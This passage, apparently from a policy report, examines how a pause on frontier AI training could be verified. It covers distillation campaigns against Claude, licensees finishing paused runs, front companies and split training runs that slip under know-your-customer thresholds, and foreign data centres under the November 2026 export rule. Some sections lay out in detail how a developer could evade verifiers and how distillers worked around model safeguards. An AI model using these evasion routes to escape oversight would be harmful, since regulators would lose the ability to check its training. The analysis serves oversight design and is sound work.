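Here q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, p(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. L is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. A licensee with the teacher's weights can compute q for every token. An ordinary customer usually sees only the token the teacher produced, so q becomes 1 for that token and 0 for the rest. The customer therefore generally needs more answers to learn as much.

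Companies often distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but the disputes concern copying by competitors. Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China, made the most detailed accusations of 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the February figures in the table, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the September figures. An exchange is one request and its response.

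| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not given | February |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | not given | February |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | not given | February |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | September |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | September |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | September |
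| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | September |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | September |

In February Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts across the three campaigns. It linked them to the companies through network addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In September Anthropic added that SenseTime had bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax ran a reselling service through a shell company.

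Between the two reports, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) covered a separate accusation in June, whose count may overlap with the later report's. Just Security recounts that OpenAI also told a congressional committee about distillation by DeepSeek employees, and that Google documented attempts to extract capabilities from its Gemini models. In September, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their AI strategy, according to CyberScoop.

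The accused companies have said little in public. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the Chinese newspaper Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's industry research institute, who called distillation a common technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's technology. In 2025, DeepSeek responded to an earlier suspicion by saying that its R1 model had not learned from reasoning examples copied from OpenAI, though the web pages in its training data might contain some AI-written text. When the White House made a similar accusation in April 2026, the Chinese embassy dismissed it as "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

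Anthropic has a commercial interest in these claims and outsiders cannot inspect its logs, but its attributions are specific, and the agencies' list includes five of the seven companies it named in September. It is far less certain how much the copying helped. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said copying lets foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures do not measure what distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole.

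If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges yielded 2,000 tokens of usable text, the total would be about 3 × 10^11 tokens. Training the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on all of them would take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2 percent of the compute used to pre-train it. The developer would still have to pre-train the model or start from someone else's base model, but the exchanges would save it the work of producing good examples of reasoning, coding and tool use. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could do this extra training in about two days, so a verifier who watches for large runs would probably miss it.

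### Consent and copying

A pause can restrict transfers that both sides agree to, because the sender is known, has made commitments, and keeps contracts, invoices and access records. The paused developer can stop sending new weights, data and research notes, and a regulator can penalise it if it doesn't. This works only for future transfers. A developer that has published a model's weights for anyone to download can't take them back.

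Contracts are much less effective against copying. Anthropic's terms of service already banned what it accuses the Chinese companies of doing. It now relies on blocking suspicious accounts, asking some users to prove their identity, and showing summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. These technical defences have some effect. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model after the safeguards spoiled the results, but its staff then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker protection.

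A pause still limits copying indirectly, because copiers cannot distil a model that has not been built. Lifland and colleagues use this argument to support limiting the pace of American companies even if China does not join, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. The argument is sound for capabilities that only the paused developer would have reached. But a pause does not stop copiers from catching up with models already on sale, and a longer pause gives them more time to do so.

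A dishonest developer might also let a friendly company collect millions of its model's answers and later claim they were stolen. The developer's conduct would help a verifier distinguish this from real theft. A real victim bans the accounts, changes its defences and warns other companies while the copying is under way, whereas an accomplice leaves high-volume accounts open, or gives them unusual discounts or access to full reasoning text.

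### Developer A pauses and partner B trains the successor

Suppose developer A planned a pre-training run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and paused it at 60 percent. Partner B holds a licence to A's weights, including unfinished models, and owns a cluster of about 40,000 H100-equivalents, the size Microsoft used for MAI-Base-2. B could finish the run in about 10 days, compared with 26 days from scratch.

A's embedded evaluators would see from the logs that the training job had stopped. They would also find a saved copy of the half-trained model and see that the chips were now answering customers' questions. If they examined outgoing traffic, they might notice a large file being sent to B. But if B is A's cloud provider, as Microsoft is for OpenAI, the weights may already be in B's data centers, so A wouldn't need to send anything. The evaluators would correctly report that A was keeping its promise.

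New contract terms could give them more to check. The licence could let B keep running A's finished models for customers but suspend its right to train on them and its access to any unfinished ones. It could require B to report any run that starts from A's weights and let an auditor inspect that run. It should also bar A from buying, using or selling the successor during the pause, since A gives up very little if it gets the new model from B a month later. If B's licence runs for years, A cannot impose these terms alone, so B would have to agree or a law would have to override the contract.

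Transfer logs would record each time anyone copied or moved the weights, with the date, the recipient and a digital fingerprint of the file. They would show which weights B had when the pause began and any it received later. An auditor who could also examine B's new model could often tell whether B had started from A's weights by comparing the two models' parameters. Neither check would detect research ideas that A's employees shared with B in conversation.

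A matching pause by B would make most of this unnecessary, because B could not train the successor no matter what it had received. Verifiers would then need evaluators inside B as well. But B has its own customers and rivals, and may see A's pause as a chance to overtake A. In the United States, a private agreement between competitors to hold back products could also raise antitrust problems, which is a reason for the government to order the pause. If A has several licensees, all of them would have to join.

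### Safety research and ordinary business

Critics can fairly object that a freeze on all transfers would leave existing models less well understood and close much of the industry. Outside testers need access to models, and sometimes to their weights, to find dangerous behaviour. Safety researchers at different companies compare methods. A cloud provider has to hold a copy of a model's weights to serve it, and every customer who pays for an answer receives a model output.

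A narrower freeze would avoid most of that harm. It could allow hosting, testing and ordinary sales but forbid delivering unfinished models, training above a set size on the paused developer's weights, and handing over unpublished methods for training stronger models. The first two bans would be fairly easy to define and audit, but the third would not, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more capable.

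One way around this difficulty is the publication rule that Lifland and colleagues propose for safety compute. A company that must publish its work has little reason to use that compute to get ahead of its rivals, so auditors would not have to decide whether a project counts as safety research. Applied to partners, the same rule would let a paused developer publish research but not share it privately with B. However, companies under no pause would also get the results, including any that help them build stronger models.

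Even under a well-drafted freeze, a partner keeps what it learned before the freeze began. Microsoft, for example, has worked with OpenAI since 2019 and has had rights to OpenAI's confidential methods. If such a partner has its own chips and researchers, only a limit on its own training can stop it from using that knowledge.

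## Renting computing power under another name

Instead of relying on a partner's chips, a developer under a pause could rent chips from a cloud provider, a company that sells the use of its computers over the internet. If the developer signed the contract through a front company that concealed its identity, the provider would host a forbidden training run without knowing it.

### What a provider sells and what it can see

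Anyone with a credit card can rent a few AI chips by the hour. A customer who wants thousands has to negotiate the chip type, the network connecting the chips, the start date and the contract length with a sales team. The provider usually wants a deposit or proof that the customer can pay. The 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP run worked out earlier would take roughly 25 million H100-hours, which would cost about $62 million at an assumed $2.50 an hour.

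Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the provider learns a good deal from such a sale. It knows who pays, how many chips of which type the customer uses, for how long, and how the network connects them. It can also calculate the maximum FLOP the customer could have used from the chip-hours on the bill. For 25 million H100-hours, the maximum is about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times what the example run would use. The provider can learn all this without looking at the customer's data.

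The provider usually can't see what the chips are computing. Cloud contracts protect the customer's code and data, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which keeps the data encrypted so that even the provider's staff can't read it. Power use and network traffic give some hints. During pre-training, thousands of chips work in step, so power use stays high for weeks and most of the traffic runs between the chips. A service that answers users' questions tends to be busier at certain times of day and exchanges data with many outside addresses. Egan and Heim want more research on such patterns. Even if that research succeeds, a provider would learn only that a customer is probably training a large model, not whose model it is.

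### Checking the customer

Banks have faced a similar problem for decades. Under know-your-customer rules, a bank has to establish who a customer is and who stands behind it. Egan and Heim propose the same duty for American companies that rent out computing power. Their scheme would work roughly like this:

1. The government sets a threshold in total FLOP, initially about the amount used to train GPT-4, and revises it as training methods improve. Providers add up each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold.
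2. A customer near or above the threshold has to supply proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and the names of its directors and senior managers. The provider checks these against government registries.
3. The customer names its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Egan and Heim take over a US Treasury definition, which covers anyone who holds at least 25 percent of a company or has substantial control over it. The customer also says what the computing power is for and whether it will sublet any.
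4. The provider reports customers that fit a high-risk profile to the government. Examples are a company on an export blacklist, one that can't explain where its money comes from, or one that asks for far more compute than today's leading models need.
5. The provider refuses any customer that the rules exclude and cuts off one that reaches the threshold without completing the checks. It keeps records in either case.

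To enforce a pause, the government would add the paused developers and their affiliates to the list of customers that providers must refuse. A front company has a genuine certificate of incorporation, so it would pass the identity check. The scheme therefore depends on customers truthfully naming their beneficial owners, but a front company set up to hide its owner has a strong incentive to lie.

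Providers can compare the answer with evidence that is harder to fake, such as which bank account pays the invoices, whose engineers log in and ask for technical help, and where large amounts of data come from. Anthropic used evidence of this kind to link fraudulent Claude accounts to Moonshot AI. But a provider will look for such evidence only if it has a reason to, such as a legal obligation.

### From compulsory checks to voluntary reports

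The US government came closest to a scheme like this in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed requiring American companies that rent out servers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large model with the potential to help hackers.

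The reporting duty would have applied when a provider had "knowledge" of such a run. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, knowledge included awareness that a run was highly probable. Regulators could infer that awareness from wilful blindness, so a provider could not have escaped the duty by deliberately not asking.

The proposal would have been a large change for the industry. In an earlier consultation, companies and other commenters told the bureau that providers collected no standard set of information before opening an account, though they normally required an email address and a payment method. Some commenters doubted that identity checks would stop sophisticated hackers, and others warned that the checks would be costly or would drive customers to foreign providers.

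The proposal based its identity checks on an executive order from January 2021 and its reports on training runs on President Biden's order of October 2023. President Trump revoked Biden's order, which removed the legal basis for the training reports. The identity checks still have a legal basis, since the White House has listed the 2021 order among its measures against foreign hackers since the revocation. But the bureau does not appear to have completed the rule. FR Tracker's database entry on the proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), lists no final version.

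Congress then took up the idea and weakened it. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote a draft House bill in January 2026, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026). It would have required cloud providers to check the identities of foreign customers and to tell the intelligence agencies about customers linked to certain foreign entities.

In June, Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, introduced the Cloud Security Act instead. It would let providers report suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries, according to a press release from Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026). Existing law generally bars providers from giving customers' records to the government, so a company that reports misuse takes a legal risk.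 Moolenaar said in the same press release that the bill would require providers to verify their users' identities, but that describes the January draft better. The bill is listed in its official record, the House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), as providing "exceptions for notifications". The House sent it to its Judiciary Committee on 30 June, according to the same record.

The Cloud Security Act would help a provider that already suspects a problem, but would not require any provider to look for one. Like the 2024 proposal, it is about foreign customers, which leaves a gap that matters a great deal for a pause. If an American developer rented chips through an American front company with American owners, neither measure would require anyone to report it.

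Export controls may push providers further than these bills. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which aims to limit adversaries' use of American chips over the internet, but Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that it still needed approval from the Senate and the president. The Commerce Department's remote-access rule is already in force, and a data centre can hardly apply the rule's ultimate-parent test without asking who owns its customers.

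### Splitting a run to stay below the threshold

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that AI developers could divide a training run among providers or sites so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. This is called compute structuring, and it resembles a way of avoiding bank reports. American banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split large sums among several accounts or days. Congress made that practice, known as structuring, a crime.

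Suppose providers have to report every customer that passes 10^25 FLOP, and a paused developer wants to carry out the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP run. Five front companies each rent 2,000 H100s from a different provider. At the rate assumed earlier, each group does about 7 × 10^22 FLOP a day and reaches 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 72 percent of the threshold, after 103 days. Each provider would get Egan and Heim's warning at 50 percent of the threshold after about ten weeks, but never the one at 80 percent. The table shows what a regulator could find from the providers' records.

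| Records the regulator can compare | What it finds | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One provider's records | One customer with 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 72 percent |
| All five providers' records, matched by customer name | Five unrelated customers with 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP each | 72 percent each |
| All five providers' records, matched by beneficial owner | One owner with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 360 percent |

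Only the last comparison reveals the run, and it works only if the providers have recorded the true owner. The regulator also needs records of customers below the threshold, so reporting has to start at a lower level. If C is the size of the run and R is the level at which reporting starts, the developer needs more than C/R front companies to avoid all reports. If reporting starts at 10^25 FLOP, four are enough. If it starts at 10^24 FLOP, the developer would need 37, each with its own paperwork, bank account and plausible business. But 10^24 FLOP is only about $1.7 million of H100 time, so many ordinary companies would have to file reports too.

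The front companies could also take turns renting the chips, each continuing training from the weights the previous one saved. Each would need all 10,000 chips for about three weeks, which is a more conspicuous order, but each customer's total would still be 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A regulator would therefore have to add up an owner's compute over the whole pause, not just at any one time.

Competing companies may hesitate to share customer records because of antitrust and privacy law. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two providers find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. In the five-provider example, the providers would have to compare owners, all using the same identifier for each owner, because comparing company names would find no matches.

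If the five groups train at the same time, they also have to exchange updates to the model. Kryś and colleagues think providers might notice this from the volume of data and its destination addresses, even if the ownership records are false, but the providers would probably again have to share information. The traffic may also be hard to spot. In one experimental training run over the internet, groups exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could make the exchanges less frequent or less regular.

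### How easy it is to obtain a front company

The best evidence on this is *Global Shell Games* (2012), an experiment by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman. It tested corporate service providers, which set up and register companies for clients. Under international standards, such a firm should establish its client's real identity, typically with a certified copy of a passport.

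The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company discreetly. They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 service providers in 182 countries and varied the wording at random. In some emails they posed as a low-risk client. In others they hinted at links to corruption or terrorism, mentioned the international rules, or offered to pay extra to avoid them.

In 48 percent of the replies, the service provider did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent it asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the rules made no clear difference, but firms asked for certified documents much less often when the client offered to pay more.

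These percentages leave out firms that never replied, some of which may have been suspicious. The experiment is more than a decade old, and many countries have since set up registers of beneficial owners. The United States began one in January 2024, and Egan and Heim hoped it would make shell companies less useful for evasion. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the register no longer helps identify the owner of a new company in Delaware.

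After registering anonymously, each of the five front companies in the example still has to persuade a cloud provider to sign a contract worth about $12 million. A company with no history, staff or products would find that much harder than registering.

### Intermediaries in the chip trade

There is no documented case of a developer using a front company to get around a training pause. The closest evidence comes from US export controls, where investigators have accused intermediaries of obtaining chips for buyers barred from having them.

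The largest alleged case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose main data centres are in Malaysia. Senator Tom Cotton (2025), in a letter to the commerce secretary, described it as a spin-off of a company owned by the Chinese government and alleged that American chips were reaching China through a network of shell companies and subsidiaries. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*, about Megaspeed's then chief executive, reports an allegation that 240,000 restricted chips went to China.

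A know-your-customer check should catch two of the reported warning signs. American officials noticed that Megaspeed's chip imports did not match the capacity of its disclosed data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. Thairath Online, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company had imported equipment worth thousands of times its cash on hand without explaining where the money came from.

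The US Commerce and Justice departments disclosed in November 2026 that they had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. Greenwood and Cameron (2026), in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, report that investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list a month later. The Justice Department has since taken the lead in a criminal investigation. Since February 2025, Singapore has been separately investigating possible false declarations connected with server purchases.

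Megaspeed denies breaking any export rules. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes a December 2025 statement in which the company said that American and Malaysian officials and Nvidia had inspected its sites over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers. Nvidia has also called the diversion claims "debunked". Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) reports that no charges or court filings were public as of 1 December 2026.

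In a smaller case that has reached court, Singapore charged three men with fraud in early 2025, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about who would end up with the equipment. The servers, which may have contained restricted Nvidia chips, went from the United States to Singapore and then to Malaysia, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). Fortune also reported that the government did not know their final destination and that the investigation began with an anonymous tip. At about the same time, Nvidia reportedly asked the server makers Dell and Super Micro to check that their Southeast Asian customers still had the servers they had bought.

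The Megaspeed case also shows a weakness in any scheme that relies on cloud providers to check their customers. Megaspeed is itself a data-centre company, so under such a scheme it would do the checking. If a front company poses as a cloud provider, only the chip maker or server supplier can check who is behind it. Know-your-customer duties would therefore have to apply to large chip sales as well as rentals.

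### Are the largest rentals too big to hide?

Egan and Heim expect front companies to have trouble renting computing power at frontier scale because so few customers rent that much. They think most customers use either very little computing power or far more than the threshold. Chips are scarce, so customers have to place large orders in advance, and a provider about to commit tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware probably already checks its customer. A regulator could investigate the few remaining customers one by one.

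This is persuasive for the largest runs. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025. Splitting a run of that size as in the example above would take about 70 front companies with a total of 140,000 H100s. A single front company renting all those chips would be one of the biggest customers in the industry, and both its provider and its supposed competitors would wonder who it was.

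Closer to 10^25 FLOP, the argument is much weaker. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that level by mid-2025, and a start-up that rents 2,000 H100s no longer stands out. There are also many more places to rent them. In late 2025 SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, rated more than 80 companies that rent out AI chips. Smaller providers often borrow heavily to buy chips and lose money whenever they sit idle, so they have good reason to accept a customer without asking many questions.

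Larger providers are reluctant too. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the trade group i2Coalition asked the Commerce Department to let providers rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. The request is understandable, since providers can't see what their customers are training, but a front company would sign a false certification. Banks behaved similarly at first. Egan and Heim recount that few complied with American reporting rules until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, after which reports increased sharply.

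Even when a large customer attracts attention, the authorities may act too slowly. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed at least five months after American officials began investigating it, while the training run in the five-provider example takes three and a half months. A regulator enforcing a pause would need the power to suspend a customer's access within days. Cutting off access is easier with rented chips than with exported ones, because the provider can turn them off.

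Verifiers can also audit the paused developer. A front company needs about $62 million for the example run and engineers who know how to carry it out. If auditors can examine the developer's payments and its researchers' working time, the developer would have to hide both, as well as hiding its name from the provider. Such audits would not catch a wealthy owner who pays from a separate fortune and hires a separate team.

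Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose a more ambitious approach, in which verifiers would account for the use of every known AI data centre, for example by comparing declared work with readings from power meters or network devices. A forbidden run would then show up as a false or missing declaration, whoever had rented the chips. But Baker and colleagues say much of the necessary technology has yet to be built or tested, so for now verifiers have to rely mainly on contracts, ownership records and people willing to report what they know.

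## Data centres in other countries

A developer training abroad can sign the data centre contract in its own name if the pause does not apply in the host country, or if inspectors have no right to enter the building. Even if a verifier knows the address, the owner and the customer, it may have no power to stop the training run or read the logs.

A developer could openly announce a cluster in a state that has refused to join the pause, which would lead to a dispute about whose law applies. Or it could lawfully rent chips abroad and use them over the internet, because the rules restrict who may buy or import chips but not this kind of remote access. Lawmakers can close that gap by rewriting the rules. A hidden foreign site is a harder problem, since verifiers must find it before they can argue about jurisdiction. The host government may also be helping to conceal it, as the Soviet Union did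 for Weimar Germany's banned weapons programmes.

### What a state can do outside its borders

The basic rule of international law on jurisdiction comes from the *Lotus* case (1927), in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, but has wide freedom to apply its own laws to conduct abroad. The United States could therefore forbid an American developer to train a large model anywhere in the world, and fine it at home for doing so, but would need the United Arab Emirates' consent to send an inspector into a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

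A pause law would have to cover conduct abroad explicitly. American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). If a law forbade "any person" to train a model above a threshold but did not mention conduct abroad, a developer could argue that its training run in Malaysia was legal.

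A voluntary promise doesn't have this problem, because a company can make promises about its clusters in any country. It can also let embedded evaluators read the logs of its jobs on foreign machines. If it rents the building, though, the evaluators need the owner's permission to go inside.

### Renting chips that China cannot buy

The best evidence on foreign clusters comes from American export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions also cover Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so Nvidia needs a licence to sell such chips to a Chinese developer's branch in Malaysia. But until November 2026 a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to the same developer.

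That was lawful because the government did not count supplying computing power through the cloud as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, took this position in a 2009 advisory opinion. BIS reaffirmed it in 2014, years before anyone trained large language models.

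Chinese companies turned to renting access to restricted chips soon after the 2022 controls. The speech-recognition company iFlytek could not buy Nvidia's A100 chips but could still rent access to them through third parties, according to a Financial Times report cited in CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*. The Wall Street Journal later described two larger arrangements. In March 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives holding training data for a model they planned to build on about 300 rented servers. In Indonesia, a telecommunications company bought about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips for a data centre in Jakarta, which the Shanghai start-up INF Tech was to use.

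If each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s, the Jakarta cluster is equivalent to about 5,800 H100s. At the training rate assumed earlier, a training run there would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 50 days.

Megaspeed, the Singapore company accused of passing chips to China, built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Reported totals vary. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, which would buy 240,000 chips at an assumed $50,000 each, including each chip's share of the server. None of these reports shows how much of the capacity Chinese customers used to train models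 rather than serve them.

### Kimi K3

The issue became urgent in Washington in July 2026, when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI brought out a model called Kimi K3, whose benchmark results came close to those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that Moonshot had obtained servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had also used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". American companies may not sell the GB300, a Blackwell product, to Chinese companies. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), which quotes the post, adds that Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation.

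Kratsios combined two accusations that differ in law. If Moonshot acquired the servers without a licence, somebody broke the export rules. If it only rented chips in Thailand, the 2009 opinion suggests that the rental itself was legal. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in August, in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, that Kimi K3 had shown Chinese companies could still access Blackwell chips by completely legal means.

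Stanciuc was reporting on a review that BIS's enforcement staff had begun a few days after Kratsios's post. They were compiling one list of countries where black markets moved chips into China and another of countries where Chinese companies used chips remotely. The second list was unusual work for enforcement staff, because remote use was not illegal.

The number of chips Moonshot used in Thailand is not public, and Kratsios said only that the company had "likely" used them for training. The Kimi K3 case is therefore good evidence that officials thought their rules had a gap, but much weaker evidence that Moonshot needed foreign chips to build the model.

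### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, BIS announced an interim final rule to close the gap. The rule took effect three days later, and BIS is taking comments on it until 19 January 2027. It tests whether a government can control computing on another state's territory. The rule works entirely through controls on chips, so it is not a pause and does not forbid Chinese companies to train models.

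The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips with "knowledge" that they will go to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries, including China, are under such an embargo. The data centre can be anywhere in the world, and the access it provides can be "direct or indirect", so an operator cannot avoid the rule by selling through a reseller.

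Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold is about 760 H100s. A cluster of that size would need 38 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, and just over a year to reach 10^25.

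The computing power of separate data centres counts together towards the threshold if they are linked so that they share work and data as a single system. Without that provision, a customer could rent 10,000 H100s at 14 separate sites, each below the threshold. It is less certain that the provision would cover 14 unrelated operators whose only link is a customer running one job across all of them.

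The rule can also apply to a data centre after its chips have arrived. If an operator buys chips for local customers and later rents a large share of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence, because export law treats a change in an item's use or user within a country as a transfer. An operator that was already serving such customers has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. Otherwise it may face restrictions on future chip purchases.

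Operators, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking whether they are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from the listed countries. This resembles the know-your-customer duty that Congress and the Commerce Department have not managed to impose on American cloud providers, and a customer can evade either requirement by lying about its owners.

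The rule measures the capacity an operator supplies, so it applies equally to training and inference, and nobody has to tell them apart. But its main exemption depends on how the capacity is used. Operators do not need a licence to supply commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, runs some of the world's largest recommender systems and also trains large language models. An operator that rents 5,000 chips to ByteDance would have to know which of these the chips were being used for, but usually can't see that.

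The rule also requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Commerce Department considers likely places for chips to be diverted. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if they file reports, which must be monthly according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Under a pause on American developers, the exemption would still let them ship chips to these countries without a licence, which is the route a verifier needs to watch, although the monthly reports would show where the chips went.

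BIS reviews licence applications case by case, so it can approve some of them. Anyone who deliberately breaks the rule faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS can also put a foreign company on the Entity List, its main export blacklist. For countries that tolerate evasion, the text mentions import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower standing in the export control system.

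### Objections and the Remote Access Security Act

Whether BIS can do this under existing law is disputed. Its powers developed around the movement of physical goods, and Stanciuc wrote in August that it was unclear whether they extended to cloud deals. By attaching the licence to the chips, BIS avoids claiming power over cloud services as such. This approach is convincing when somebody ships a new server, but less so when a server has been in Johor for two years and only its users change. Morrison Foerster also objects that the rule makes "significant but contestable" claims about the legal status of past remote-access arrangements, which matters to operators who had relied on the older opinions.

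The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the argument over BIS's authority. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services. Crowell & Moring list Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons as backers of the Senate version. The House passed the bill in January, but it was still waiting for the Senate in August, and Stanciuc expected Nvidia and other chip companies to fight any limit on access to overseas data centres. The bill would not help much with a pause on American developers, since it covers access by foreigners.

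It is also unclear whether BIS, the Commerce Department agency that must enforce the rule, supports it. According to BIS's press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. TechSpot reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work on technology at the State Department, called this unprecedented and took it as proof that Commerce had resisted to the end. Commerce had earlier shelved its own draft rule on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Even a well-drafted rule may achieve little if officials seldom refuse licences or check on data centres.

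Much of the rule's burden falls on host countries. Before the rule came out, Wang (2026) expected it to add to the compliance work of cloud and data-centre companies in Southeast Asia (*US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*). Singapore responded by reviewing the measures, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). As of early December, operators' 90 days are still running, so it is too soon to know whether the rule has reduced Chinese developers' access to rented chips.

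### Chips, companies and people

A government that cannot enter a foreign data centre can still pressure whoever supplies, owns or runs it. The United States has its widest reach through export controls on chips. Under the foreign direct product rule, these controls apply to many chips made abroad using American technology, which the makers of nearly all leading AI chips use.

To help enforce a pause, the US government could attach conditions to each chip export licence. The operator might have to report its largest customers, keep job logs, admit inspectors at short notice and refuse any training run above the threshold. Officers from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already visit foreign buyers, with the host government's agreement, to check that goods are where they should be. A state that wants the chips badly enough may accept inspections that it would refuse in a treaty.

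This pressure is strongest before delivery. Once 10,000 chips are installed, the supplier's government can withhold new chips, spare parts and technical support, but the installed chips keep running. A developer that already has enough chips for its next model could accept the penalty and finish training it.

The parent company is easier to reach. An American court can order a company to produce records under its control even if they are stored abroad, and the CLOUD Act of 2018 makes this explicit for data that cloud providers hold for their customers. The host state can make the records harder to obtain by forbidding companies on its territory to hand them over. A court could also order the parent to make its foreign subsidiary stop training, and hold the directors in contempt if they refused.

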